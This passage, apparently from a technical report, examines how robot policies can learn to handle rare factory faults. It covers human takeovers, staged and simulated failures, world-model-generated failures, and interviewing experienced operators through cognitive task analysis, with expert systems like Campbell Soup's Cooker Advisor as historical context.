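The researchers tested the method on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They ran some tests entirely in simulation and others with a real car, which drove among simulated obstacles with a safety driver on board. Every policy began with 10,000 examples of ordinary driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. In the last round, it needed so few takeovers that the driver supplied fewer than 2,000 examples.

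Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the person has many sources of information that the policy lacks, so takeovers don't solve the problem of missing cues. They also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react. A driver can easily tell when a car is drifting off the road, but locating pins may wear for weeks without giving the person watching the robot any reason to step in.

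### RECAP

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method that combines takeovers with practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a VLA of the same name. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks, then from demonstrations of the task at hand. After that, the robots practise:

1. The robots attempt the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert teleoperator takes over to correct mistakes.
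2. A second network, called a value function, learns from all these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. A failure counts as a very large number of steps.
3. Software compares the predictions before and after each stretch of movement, and labels the movement positive or negative according to whether it went well relative to expectation.
4. The policy trains on everything, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the label is always set to positive.

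The comparison in step 3 gives the advantage of a movement. If n is the predicted number of steps remaining and the movement takes N steps, then

$$A = n_{\text{before}} - (N + n_{\text{after}}).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go. Fifty steps later, which is one second on these robots, it predicts 320. The advantage is 400 − (50 + 320) = 30, so the movement saved 30 steps compared with the first prediction. If the robot had fumbled and the new prediction were 390, the advantage would be 400 − (50 + 390) = −40. A movement counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task.

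Corrections are an exception. Amin and colleagues label every action in a takeover as positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well.

For plant faults, the result depends heavily on what counts as success, as it does when developers filter demonstrations by outcome. If a person marks a justified stop as a failure, the value function learns that stopping leads to a bad outcome, and the policy learns to avoid stopping. Marking the stop as a success would prevent this, but someone would have to recognise that it was justified.

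In the box-assembly task, the robot had ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and stack it in a crate. Each of two rounds added 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then roughly doubled in the second. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π\*0.6* (2025), the robot also assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Flat sheets sometimes stuck together, and the robot had to put the extra ones back. This minor problem counts as a plant fault because it starts in the material, and it happened often enough for the robot to practise handling it.

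The espresso task was to make a double shot on a commercial machine within 200 seconds without spilling coffee or dropping the filter holder. Training with practice and corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning only on demonstrations. The robot made drinks for 13 hours straight.

In a third experiment, researchers tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid the shirt flat in a position that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Nobody took over during these attempts, so the robot learned entirely from its own successes and failures. This is encouraging for known faults that a factory can reproduce hundreds of times, but few factories could do that with a damaged press tool.

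Amin and colleagues wrote that corrections alone are "unlikely to fix all issues" because taking over disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. In a revised version of *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) dropped that sentence but added a test that supports it. On folding T-shirts and shorts, a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one that also learned from the robot's unassisted attempts. They also state that they tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its data. The high success rates therefore show what practice can do for problems that arise during practice, but not how the policies would handle a fault that never came up.

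### Takeovers in daily use

In the post *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), two companies describe using Physical Intelligence's models with paying customers. Both use π0.6, the model π\*0.6 was developed from, fine-tuned on demonstrations without RECAP.

Weave's robots fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's earlier training, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. A remote team stepped in when the robot had trouble, and these interventions provided data for the next model.

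Ultra doesn't define autonomy. Weave measures it as a share of total time, and if Ultra does the same, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. This is impressive for work with so many kinds of item and packaging. But the figure doesn't show whether people spent those minutes on dropped parcels or on something more unusual, such as a fault in the packing equipment. Rare faults also have little time to occur in a single shift.

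Ultra also reports that π0.6 handles edge cases better than earlier models because it chooses from a wider range of recovery strategies and persists with them more. This is the claim most relevant to rare faults, but Ultra reports it only as a qualitative observation, without a separate figure. The company also reports a higher overall success rate, but that gain could come entirely from handling common problems better.

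### How good the corrections are

People often do poorly when they take over from a robot, contrary to RECAP's convenient rule that corrections are always good. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people familiar with teleoperation to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers judged each action against a highly successful reference policy for the same task. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

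Actions during takeovers were also worse than those in ordinary demonstrations. After a typical takeover action, reaching the goal took 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeover segments, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. Takeover actions may be worse because takeovers usually start from an awkward position that the person didn't choose.

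The gap may be smaller in practice. The participants steered with a desktop controller that allowed only simple movements, and some of their actions may have scored badly because the reference policy had learned a different approach, such as grasping from the other side. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a correction is right because a person made it.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, reports a more serious problem with takeovers on a humanoid robot. To take over, an operator wearing motion-capture equipment first has to match the robot's posture, and even skilled operators then tend to hesitate or pull their hands back. A policy that copied these takeovers often hesitated too, and it did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster.

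Both groups got better results by treating corrections as hints. *ROVE* trained a value function to pick out the useful parts of each takeover. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave the robot a small bonus for trying what the person had done, then had it learn from the results whether to keep doing it. On a real two-armed robot, their method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half the trials, whereas a method that combined copying with trial and error never completed the task.

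These methods need many attempts to separate good corrections from bad ones. A fault that happens once a year may yield only one correction, and it might be another year before that correction can be tested.

A correct recovery can also teach a policy how to fix a mistake without teaching it how to avoid one. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, give the example of a robot that drops an object on the way to its destination and an operator who takes over and picks it up. They therefore had operators finish the correction, return the objects to where they started and demonstrate the whole task. On a task of inserting a marker into a holder, this raised success after the first round from 14% to 38%. By the second round, the policies did equally well with or without these extra demonstrations, so the benefit was mainly faster learning.

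After the robot at the press forces a blank onto worn pins, a remote helper might take over and carefully lift the blank out. It would be more useful for the robot to learn to notice the poor fit earlier and stop.

Ankile and colleagues also report that people and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 supervised episodes across three precise tasks. This helps factories because production can continue while the robot learns. But the 98% includes human help, so it doesn't measure how well the robots work alone. On the marker task, the policies working alone still failed about half the time after two rounds.

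### What takeovers leave out

A takeover can only record a fault that occurs while someone is supervising. The two rounds of box assembly came to 1,920 attempts, or 320 hours if each had lasted the full ten minutes. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 hours would have about a 15% chance of appearing in that time.

The supervisor also has to notice the fault. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and seldom in response to a single bad action. This may be partly because the study's protocol had participants watch for unsuccessful behaviour or a lack of progress. Stalling was also far from a full explanation of their decisions. In new data, a rule based on it identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, more than the alternatives did, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct.

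If remote helpers behave similarly, they will miss faults that let the robot keep working, such as a worn feeder track or a press that sounds wrong. The robot would then record hours of apparently good work, and training on that data could make it more likely to keep ignoring the fault.

Operators may also become less attentive as robots improve. Ankile and colleagues note that when a policy makes fewer mistakes, the operator becomes "increasingly passive". An operator who has watched a robot load 5,000 good blanks may not look closely at the next one.

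Even a helper who notices a problem may not know what to do. The people in these studies were experts at steering robots. Weave and Ultra don't say how much their remote staff know about the equipment or materials involved. That knowledge may not matter much for folding shirts or packing parcels, but it would at the silent feeder, where a helper who doesn't know about drive faults would probably clear the track at every stop. RECAP's rule would then label this wrong response as positive, and the policy would learn from it.

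An experienced operator standing beside the feeder would make better decisions, but her corrections could depend on cues the robot can't sense, as her demonstrations did. The best teacher would be someone with her knowledge who relies only on the robot's sensor data.

Finally, the right response may be something the robot can't do. A helper who suspects worn pins would pause the robot and phone a fitter to replace them by hand. The takeover data would show an arm standing still. Even that might be missing, because the *ROVE* researchers cut the pause between the policy's last action and the person's first from their recordings. This is sensible when the operator is only getting into position, but in a factory someone might be using the pause to work out what is wrong.

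### Pooling rare faults across a fleet

A company with hundreds of robots doesn't have to wait long for rare events, and Ultra says it is scaling towards hundreds of deployments. If a company runs 300 press-loading robots for 2,000 hours a year each, the once-a-year press fault would occur about 300 times a year across the fleet, compared with the five examples expected in a million hours of general factory video. Even a fault that occurs once in 20,000 hours would happen about 30 times a year.

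What one robot learns from a takeover can also reach every other robot quickly. In the revised version of their paper, Amin and colleagues report that each round of retraining took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Spread over many chips, the work takes less than a day. A fleet could retrain every week, so a robot in one factory could learn from a jam that happened in another a few days earlier.

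The helpers would learn too. If ten people supervised those 300 robots, each would see the once-a-year fault about 30 times a year. After a few months, they might know it better than a press worker who has seen it five times in her career. This weakens the objection that remote staff lack an operator's experience, provided the helpers find out what was wrong. Someone on site would have to report that the pins were worn or the drive had failed, and the company would have to attach that report to the recording.

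This reply seems right for known faults that visibly stop the robot and occur at many sites, where takeovers could eventually close most of the gap. It is weaker for faults that nobody notices, such as worn pins, which a fleet of 300 robots can miss as easily as a single robot can. Pooling can also spread bad habits. If the remote team always clears a stopped feeder, every robot in the fleet will learn to do the same.

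The first robot to encounter a new type of fault also has no training for it, so the factory depends on whoever is supervising. A fault with a purely local cause may never occur anywhere else.

A company could learn more from each of these first encounters by recreating it. Ankile and colleagues found that failures often cluster. One policy had 95% of its failures in 25% of the starting positions. They had operators put the objects back where the robot had failed and try again, and also use positions it had not yet tried. Together with a value function, this raised final success by 10 to 34 percentage points over ordinary takeovers. It worked because anyone can put a marker back in the same spot on a table. To recreate a plant fault, the factory would have to keep the worn pins and refit them.

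## Staged and simulated failures

A company can also stage failures by hand, as Ge and colleagues did with missed tubes and leftover rubbish, or simulate them on a computer. A fault that occurs once a year across a whole fleet could then appear hundreds of times in the training data. This seriously challenges the fourth premise, because a fault's rarity no longer matters if people can reproduce it.

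### Exploring around successful demonstrations

A trained policy can supply its own mistakes. Xue and colleagues, whose RESample data raised success on real tasks from 40% to 56%, used this procedure:

1. Train a policy on successful demonstrations, along with a second network that scores how well those demonstrations support a given action in a given situation.
2. Run the policy until it reaches a delicate moment, such as a grasp or a placement. Software recognises these moments from slow arm movement with the gripper engaged.
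3. Sample several possible continuations from the policy.
4. Keep the one that best combines straying from the demonstrations with returning to them.
5. Add it to the demonstrations and retrain.

For step 4, they choose the continuation τ that satisfies

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \min\big(J_{\text{stray}}(\tau),\; J_{\text{return}}(\tau)\big).$$

J_stray is high when the demonstrations give little support to the first part of the continuation, and J_return is high when they strongly support the rest. Using the lower of the two scores rules out both a continuation that never leaves the usual path and one that knocks the cup off the table.

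In simulation, a small policy's average success rate rose from 77.0% to 89.0%. Physical Intelligence's much larger π0 improved only from 90.9% to 92.9%, partly because it had less room to improve. It is unclear how much the careful selection matters. In one comparison, the success rate was 68.5% without extra data, 74.8% with unselected attempts by the policy and 76.5% with selected ones. But the paper's main results include a rate of 89.0% for what appears to be the same policy and tasks.

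The method saves labor because no person has to demonstrate a recovery, but the policy has to discover each recovery by itself. The method also defines a good recovery as a return to what the demonstrators did. That definition works for a crooked blank, but when pins are worn, the right response is to stop and call a fitter, which would score low on J_return if the demonstrations never show it.

### Provoking failures in a digital twin

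In Recova, Liu and colleagues used a language-model program to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real workstation. The program starts from models of the robot and the objects, then adjusts the objects' positions and how they touch until a real recording, replayed in the twin, matches the real camera images.

Next, the program attempts the task in the twin. When an attempt fails, it diagnoses the problem, names a correction, such as "push the stuck ring down", and writes and tests code to carry it out. Successful corrections become training data for the recovery policy. The program developed 25 of these corrections for four tasks without breaking anything or needing a person to reset the scene.

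Training then moved to the real robots, and most of the reported improvement came after that. Average success reached 77.5% only after the team added the robots' successful attempts and people's demonstrations to the training data, so the increase doesn't measure the twin's contribution alone. On one task, takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes to none of seven. During a later 14-minute session with four workstations, people were in control for 11% of the robots' combined time.

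The robot itself caused some of the failures that look like plant faults, such as a ring catching on the tip of its peg or a pencil jamming in its tray. The ring and the peg were in good condition. The program finds failures by attempting the task, so it finds those that clumsy attempts produce. In a simulated copy of our press, the locating pins would not wear, however many blanks the program loaded, unless someone had programmed them to.

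### Generating failures with a world model

Simulators take work to build, and their images don't look quite real. A world model avoids both problems. It is a network trained on robot recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned actions. Given a wrong action, it should produce a realistic video of the consequences.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, started with successful real demonstrations and altered the actions around the moment of grasping. The gripper closed late, closed weakly or stayed open, or the arm moved off to one side. A world model turned each altered sequence into a video. The researchers derived each correction label from the alteration, so if they had shifted the arm two steps to the left, the label was to move it two steps to the right.

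Four automatic checks then removed implausible videos. One used a vision-language model to judge whether each video showed a real failure without visual glitches. The others tested whether the arm's apparent movement matched its commands, whether its joints could move that way, and whether points in the image moved smoothly. The checks discarded 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000.

A vision-language model trained on this data scored 81.3% for correction accuracy on generated failures, but only 47.2% on real ones. A robot using its corrections recovered from 46% of failures in one test and 40% in another. With corrections from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which did not have this training, the recovery rates were 36% and 30%. Each test had 50 runs, so the difference was five runs per test.

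Li and colleagues chose their four types of failure because current world models could reproduce them reliably. This is sensible for a first experiment, but it means the generator's abilities determined which failures the model learned to correct, regardless of which are common or costly in practice.

World models also tend to predict success too often, since most of their training data shows success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested one on simulated action sequences known to fail, and it predicted success for 80% of them. To correct this, they altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran them in simulation or on a real arm to see which failed, and trained the model on the results. Over four training runs, the share of failing sequences that the model predicted would succeed fell to between 30% and 43%. In one run, however, the share of successful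 sequences that it wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. The correction also worked better on some kinds of error left out of the training than on others.

So a world model may need examples of real or simulated failures before it can generate more. Simulated failures may be enough for simple errors. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained world models on 62,000 simulated grasps, many of which pushed or dropped the object. The models then reproduced videos of real failures more accurately.

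Another approach is to reuse the few real failures that a company has recorded. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) did this for a two-armed robot that stacks reels of electronic components. They took the arm's motion from a recording of a dropped reel, transferred it into a recording of a successful run, and used a world model to generate the result. From 23 recorded failures they made 75 new clips. A failure detector trained with these clips caught 33 of 36 real failures and raised no false alarms in 41 normal runs. The best detector trained without them caught 28 and raised false alarms in five runs.

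This method transfers the arm's motion, but most plant faults lie elsewhere, so it is less suited than it looks to faults that a company has recorded only once or twice. If an arm loads a blank onto worn pins, copying its motion into a scene with good pins will not copy the wear. The clips were also used to train a detector, which learns to detect a dropped reel but not how to respond to it.

### Plant faults in real cells and process simulators

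Plant faults matter because they can stop a line even when the robot makes no execution error. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports three such pauses during a robot's long run on an electric-motor production line in South Korea. Solder jammed in a feeder once and needed maintenance, and the operator twice forgot to load cables into the holder.

Few studies stage plant faults, though some faults, such as an empty cable holder, would be very easy to stage. Most of these studies record the faults to train or test detectors. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), researchers gave a cabling robot no cable, or a pen in place of one, and recorded the forces and joint movements that followed. A cloned policy controlled the robot, but the recordings were used to test alarms and contain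 no corrections for the policy to learn from.

The largest collection of staged faults, described in *FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026), is the basis for much of *FactoryBench*. It contains 10,662 runs by two industrial robots, and about 72% of the runs include one of 27 types of fault. The team loosened fixtures, added weight to a robot's joints and stripped threads. They recorded the runs in about seven weeks, whereas a single press that failed once a year would take centuries to produce as many faults. But the robots followed scripted programs and nobody corrected the faults, so the data shows how a loose fixture affects the forces on a robot, but not how an operator would respond.

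The team also simulated six types of fault and trained detectors on the output, but these detectors could not pick out faults on the real robots. The team then adjusted the simulator to match the motor current in real runs with one particular fault, an altered load. A detector's score on that fault rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement did not carry over to the other robot, and the adjustment required recordings of the real fault. Detectors trained on real faults recognised the types in their training data but did little better than chance on others.

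The closest thing to training a policy on corrections for a staged jam comes from a robot assembly contest. *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (2026) reports that one team trained its robot on 600 simulated and 400 real episodes that included two kinds of error. For one kind, which included a stuck pin, the robot learned to pull back completely, realign and try again. This skill is useful, but it assumes that the pin and the hole are free of defects.

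Simulators of chemical plants are better suited to an operator's decisions because they model the whole process instead of one robot arm. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a public simulator with fault scenarios, alarms, backup equipment and safety interlocks. Different decision-makers can face the same fault in it with the same set of operator actions. Its developers built it for language-model agents that reason about a fault and propose actions, which are checked. *From Detection to Action* (2026) takes a similar approach. An experienced operator could presumably use such a simulator too, and a policy could learn from recordings of her decisions. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for a factory robot.

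### When produced failures can close the gap

Staging or simulating failures can teach a robot the right behaviour only if three conditions hold. A person or search program must identify the fault, the staged or simulated version must have the same physics and cues as the real one, and the response taught must be what a competent operator would do. The table gives a rough judgment for several kinds of failure.

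| Failure | Will anyone think of it? | Can people reproduce it with its cues? | Is the right response clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp or dropped part | Exploration can find it | Yes, often in simulation | Yes, try again |
| Missing or wrong part | Usually | Yes, by hand or in simulation | Usually |
| Familiar jam | Yes | Yes, by hand | Yes, if the cause is known |
| Worn pins or feeder track | Usually | With worn parts, but poorly in simulation | Depends on how worn they are |
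| Grinding drive | Sometimes | With a damaged drive and a microphone | Yes, once diagnosed |
| Hard batch of steel | Usually | With steel kept from a bad batch | Often a judgment call |
| New type of fault | No | No | No |

The fourth premise is probably too strong for missing parts and familiar jams. A factory could leave the cable holder empty fifty times in an afternoon and record what a good operator does each time. Ge and colleagues' results with staged execution errors suggest that this many robot examples can make a large difference.

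Staging every fault in a log still leaves out the faults that were never logged. If the factory with 400 logged stoppages and an unseen share of 9% staged every type in its log, about one in eleven of its future stoppages would still be of a type it had never staged. Operators may know of some faults that the log doesn't name. Known faults could also be combined automatically, and 30 faults make 435 pairs. A simulator could run every pair, including ones nobody had thought of, such as slightly worn pins with slightly hard steel. But this only works if the simulator gets the physics of both faults right.

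Physically staging a fault reproduces the real physics without any modelling, but it can be expensive or dangerous, and no factory would crack a press frame to collect data. Staged faults can also carry cues that real ones lack. In the *FactoryNet* recordings, the day, the robot's program and its speed setting partly predicted whether a run contained a fault. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the day instead of the fault, much as the driving policy learned to rely on the brake light. *FactoryNet* addressed this by testing within single recording sessions.

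Computer-generated faults have a different bias, because developers tend to remove the subtle ones. Petersen and colleagues discarded 5,138 of their 37,500 simulated fault runs because the fault left no measurable trace. Such filtering keeps the labels accurate, but it makes the remaining faults easier to detect than real ones are likely to be. It might also remove examples of early wear.

Of these conditions, researchers have studied the right response least. RESample, Recova and the world-model methods all assume that the original task is still worth finishing, so a program can work out the correction. With plant faults, a person usually has to decide what to do. For *FactoryBench*, robotics experts looked up each staged fault in the robot manufacturer's error codes and used the recommended steps. When no code fitted, as with a misaligned peg, they wrote the steps themselves. This works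 well for faults with an agreed procedure, but it would work less well for a hard batch of steel, where the best choice may depend on how urgent the order is and how many cracked parts the customer will accept.

Even when the right response to a fault is clear, a staged recording can leave out how the worker identifies the fault. If the demonstrator already knows that the feeder's drive is damaged, she will lock the machine out immediately. The recording would then show what looks like an ordinary stopped feeder followed by a lock-out, which is the same problem as with the silent recordings. It would be better to stage several faults that look alike and not tell her which one is present, so that the recording shows her listening, opening the drive housing or checking the track to find out.

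## Drawing out what experienced operators know

Before a company can stage faults, it needs to know which ones are worth staging and which look alike. Experienced operators usually know this. They may also be able to explain their reasons and the options they rejected, which cameras don't record, so asking them is a fairly cheap way to supplement the recordings. But skilled people often describe their own skill badly.

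### What experts leave out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called the part we can't tell tacit knowledge. An operator who seats a blank by feel has tacit knowledge of how a good blank sits. As she gets better at the job, its steps merge and need less of her attention, so she has less to report when asked.

Surgeons have to explain procedures to trainees, so researchers can measure what they omit. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who described it from memory alone left out almost 70% of what a novice would need.

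*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) sorts the omissions by type. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for uncovering the thinking behind skilled work. They also interviewed three other surgeons and compiled a reference list of 46 steps.

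| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The researchers compared transcripts with the list, so they presumably counted an action as left out if a surgeon performed it without mentioning it. A robot trained on the video would still have a record of that action, but not of an unspoken decision, so interviews are most useful for drawing out decisions.

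The experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer used the method's questions. They still missed a third, which is a good reason to interview several people. If three experts each missed a third of the steps independently, only about 4% would be missing from all three accounts. The real figure would probably be higher, because practice is likely to make the same steps automatic for everyone. The study was also very small, and its list of steps might leave out any that none of the surgeons mentioned.

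### Asking about one real incident

If an interviewer asks an operator how she deals with jams, she will probably give the answer in the manual. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed while studying fire commanders, the interviewer instead asks about one real event. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents the method as extending an older interview technique with questions about cues and about how typical the situation seemed.

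The method suits rare faults. Klein and MacGregor (1988) point out in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that many trained people can solve a field's common problems, so expertise often shows only in the rare ones.

In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore (2024) divide the interview into four passes through the same story. Suppose the interviewee is our feeder operator.

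In the first pass, the operator chooses an incident in which she must have made the decisions herself, and tells it from start to finish with as little interruption as possible. Klein and MacGregor look for recent incidents, usually from the past three months, that a less experienced person might have been unable to handle. They also look for mistakes, which reveal a lot about how people use what they know. She picks an afternoon when the feeder stopped three times.

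In the second pass, the interviewer tells the operator's story back to her, asks her to correct it, and draws up a timeline with her. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the American health research agency AHRQ, recommends that the timeline include what the person thought and perceived as well as events such as alarms. The machine's log can supply the times of the stops.

The third pass focuses on decision points, the moments when she, or someone else in her place, could have acted differently. At each one, the interviewer asks what she saw, heard and felt, what she expected to happen, what else she could have done and what she wished she had known. It also helps to ask whether the situation reminded her of an earlier one. One fire commander ordered a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

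In the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions about what a novice would have done, what the operator would do differently with hindsight, and how she would have responded if some of the facts had been different.

For the invented afternoon, the result might look like this:

| Time | What a camera would show | Cues she used | Options | Her choice and reason | What a novice might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
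| 13:10 | She removes a stuck part and restarts the feeder | First stop of the day | Clear it, or inspect the track | Clears it, because a bent part turns up most days | The same |
| 13:50 | She removes a stuck part and restarts the feeder | The part is straight and stuck in the same place as the last one | Clear it, or inspect the track | Clears it, but now suspects the track and will inspect it if the feeder stops again | Clear it and think no more about it |
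| 14:20 | She removes a part, touches the track and makes a phone call | Third stop in the same place, and her fingertip catches on a worn edge | Restart, run more slowly, or stop | Leaves it off and calls a fitter, because slowing down would only delay the next jam | Clear it again, or blame the parts |

The first two rows would look the same on video, even though the operator changed her mind about the cause between them. A policy cloned from the video would have no basis for treating the second stop differently from the first. With the table, a developer would know to have the robot keep track of where each part got stuck and whether it was bent.

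The "what if" questions can also bring out methods that more recording would not capture. At the silent feeder, the operator could hear whether the drive was grinding, so she never demonstrated how to check without hearing it. If an interviewer asks what she would do while wearing ear defenders, she might say that she would lock the machine out and turn the drive by hand to feel for roughness, which a robot might also be able to do.

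These interviews take little time compared with the recording. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, 31 people from the emergency services gave a little over 51 hours of interviews, or about an hour and forty minutes each. At that rate, one interview for each of the 36 one-off types of stoppage in the factory's log would take about 60 hours, plus time for analysis.

However, people may forget a feeder jam sooner than a fire. Klein and MacGregor found that memories of critical incidents seemed good even after a year or more, but some of those incidents had put lives at risk. A factory that already uses head cameras could interview the operator the day after a jam and replay the footage for her.

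### The specialist at Campbell Soup

In the 1980s, many companies tried to put specialists' knowledge into expert systems, programs that give advice by applying if-then rules. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985), an exhibition wall text, puts the number then used in industry at several hundred. Programmers worked out the rules by talking to the specialists.

One of them was the Cooker Advisor, which Campbell Soup developed with help from Texas Instruments to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilise canned food. The exhibition text includes one of its rules: if the temperature is wrong at a certain cooling spray, the air signals to and from the controller are correct, and the valve is not open, then the valve isn't working properly. This is a written form of what Rasmussen called rule-based behaviour. The program used backward chaining, which means it started with a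 possible conclusion and checked whether its conditions held.

Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that Aldo Cimino, one of the experts on the project, was retiring after 44 years, and that Campbell reportedly planned to replace him with the system instead of training apprentices. Oravec says the system gauged how long to cook the products, but the printed rule about the valve doesn't fit that description and seems to be better evidence of what the program did.

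It is less clear how well the system worked, because neither account gives a success rate. Oravec calls it an early example of a "successful" expert system (the quotation marks are in the original). Figures do exist for XCON, which chose the components for orders of Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. By 1986, it had about 2,500 rules and had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. But XCON chose from a known catalogue of parts, while nobody has a complete list of the ways a cooker can fail.

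In a television programme from early 1986, summarised in smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, said that expert systems could do only about 80 or 90 percent as well as experts. He suggested calling them "competent systems", because beginners follow rules while experts recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and do what worked then. The percentages were his own estimate, but factory managers might be very happy with a robot that handled faults 80 percent as well as their best operator, as long as it could recognise faults it couldn't handle.

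Expert systems were poor at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that systems built for a single task often contained no statement of those limits. If a cooker's thermometer failed and nobody had written a rule about thermometers, the program might go on looking for a faulty valve.

According to Oravec, expert systems attracted considerable corporate, university and military support in the 1980s and early 1990s. Oravec contrasts their focus on individual experts with the shared knowledge of wikis and recommendation systems, which became popular with the rise of the internet. Expert systems that relied on rules experts could state also left out tacit knowledge. For example, an operator may recognise a bad sound without being able to give a rule for identifying it.

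Some of these problems are smaller today. A language model can use an operator's account in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate it into formal rules. A robot can also combine the account with recorded data. Someone still has to keep the account up to date, because advice about the feeder's track may become wrong when the factory buys a different feeder.

### Talking during the work

Workers can also explain their thinking as they work. The 20 participants in *IndEgo*, who ranged from beginners to experts, narrated their thoughts. In some sessions, two people stood at identical setups, and the more experienced one taught the other by demonstrating and talking. This format is promising for drawing out what experts know about faults, because a learner will ask about the kinds of decisions that surgeons leave out when they teach.

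Workers' narration seems to convey much of what a task involves. A model given only transcripts of what the workers said correctly answered 67.3% of questions about the longer recordings. Sound was less helpful for spotting mistakes on video. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 0.38 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect, and slightly lowered the scores of two smaller models. Removing the sound could improve the results in noisy places. Much stronger models have appeared since and may make better use of the same recordings.

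Words can also state the purpose of an action, which images don't. When people labelled the same moment in one *IndEgo* recording, one wrote "hold metal bar" and another wrote "assist coworker". Both labels are accurate, but only the second explains why the worker was holding the bar.

FARMAR, a project with €1.79 million in European funding, plans to turn demonstrations and speech directly into robot instructions. Moore (2026), in *AI-Powered Robots Learn Real-World Tasks From Human Experts*, reports that farmers will show and explain their routines, and software will convert their spoken notes into steps for ground vehicles and drones. The farmers will be able to review and adjust the robots' work in an app, which gives them a chance to notice what they forgot to mention. Moore suggests that manufacturers might also use the approach in future. The announcement, from June 2026, reports no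 results.

Language models could also run the interviews. The method's questions follow a fairly regular pattern, so a model could ask them after every shift with an unusual stoppage, in the operator's own language and with access to the machine's log. Brown and colleagues advise interviewers to become near-experts in the work, and a model could read every manual in the plant. It could less easily go to the feeder with the operator and ask her to point things out. A model might also suggest plausible answers that she accepts because she is tired, and it is unclear whether she would be as frank with it as with a person.

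A maintenance supervisor could presumably learn to conduct the interviews. Militello (2026) describes simplified methods for practitioners who have not studied cognitive psychology.

### From the interview to the robot

The best evidence that this knowledge can be passed on comes from training people. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which training based on cognitive task analysis raised scores by an average of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained this way would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. But trainees can ask questions and connect an explanation with what they already understand, while a developer has to choose a form for the knowledge that the robot can use.

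The most direct option is an explicit rule outside the policy. An engineer could use the table to write a rule that if the feeder stops three times in two hours at the same place, and the removed parts were straight, the robot must leave the feeder off and call a fitter. This requires a counter, a record of where each part got stuck and a way to check whether parts are straight. The policy doesn't need retraining, and the operator can read the rule and say whether it is right. XCON shows that large collections of such rules can work well when the task is clearly defined. At the feeder, though, a rule will help only with faults that someone thought to mention.

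A developer could also give a VLA the operator's account as text. Physical Intelligence's work on step-by-step coaching and written memory summaries suggests that a robot could keep track of the stoppages and follow an instruction such as "feel along the track for a worn edge". But that work involved mostly household tasks, and the robot would need a sense of touch good enough to find the edge.

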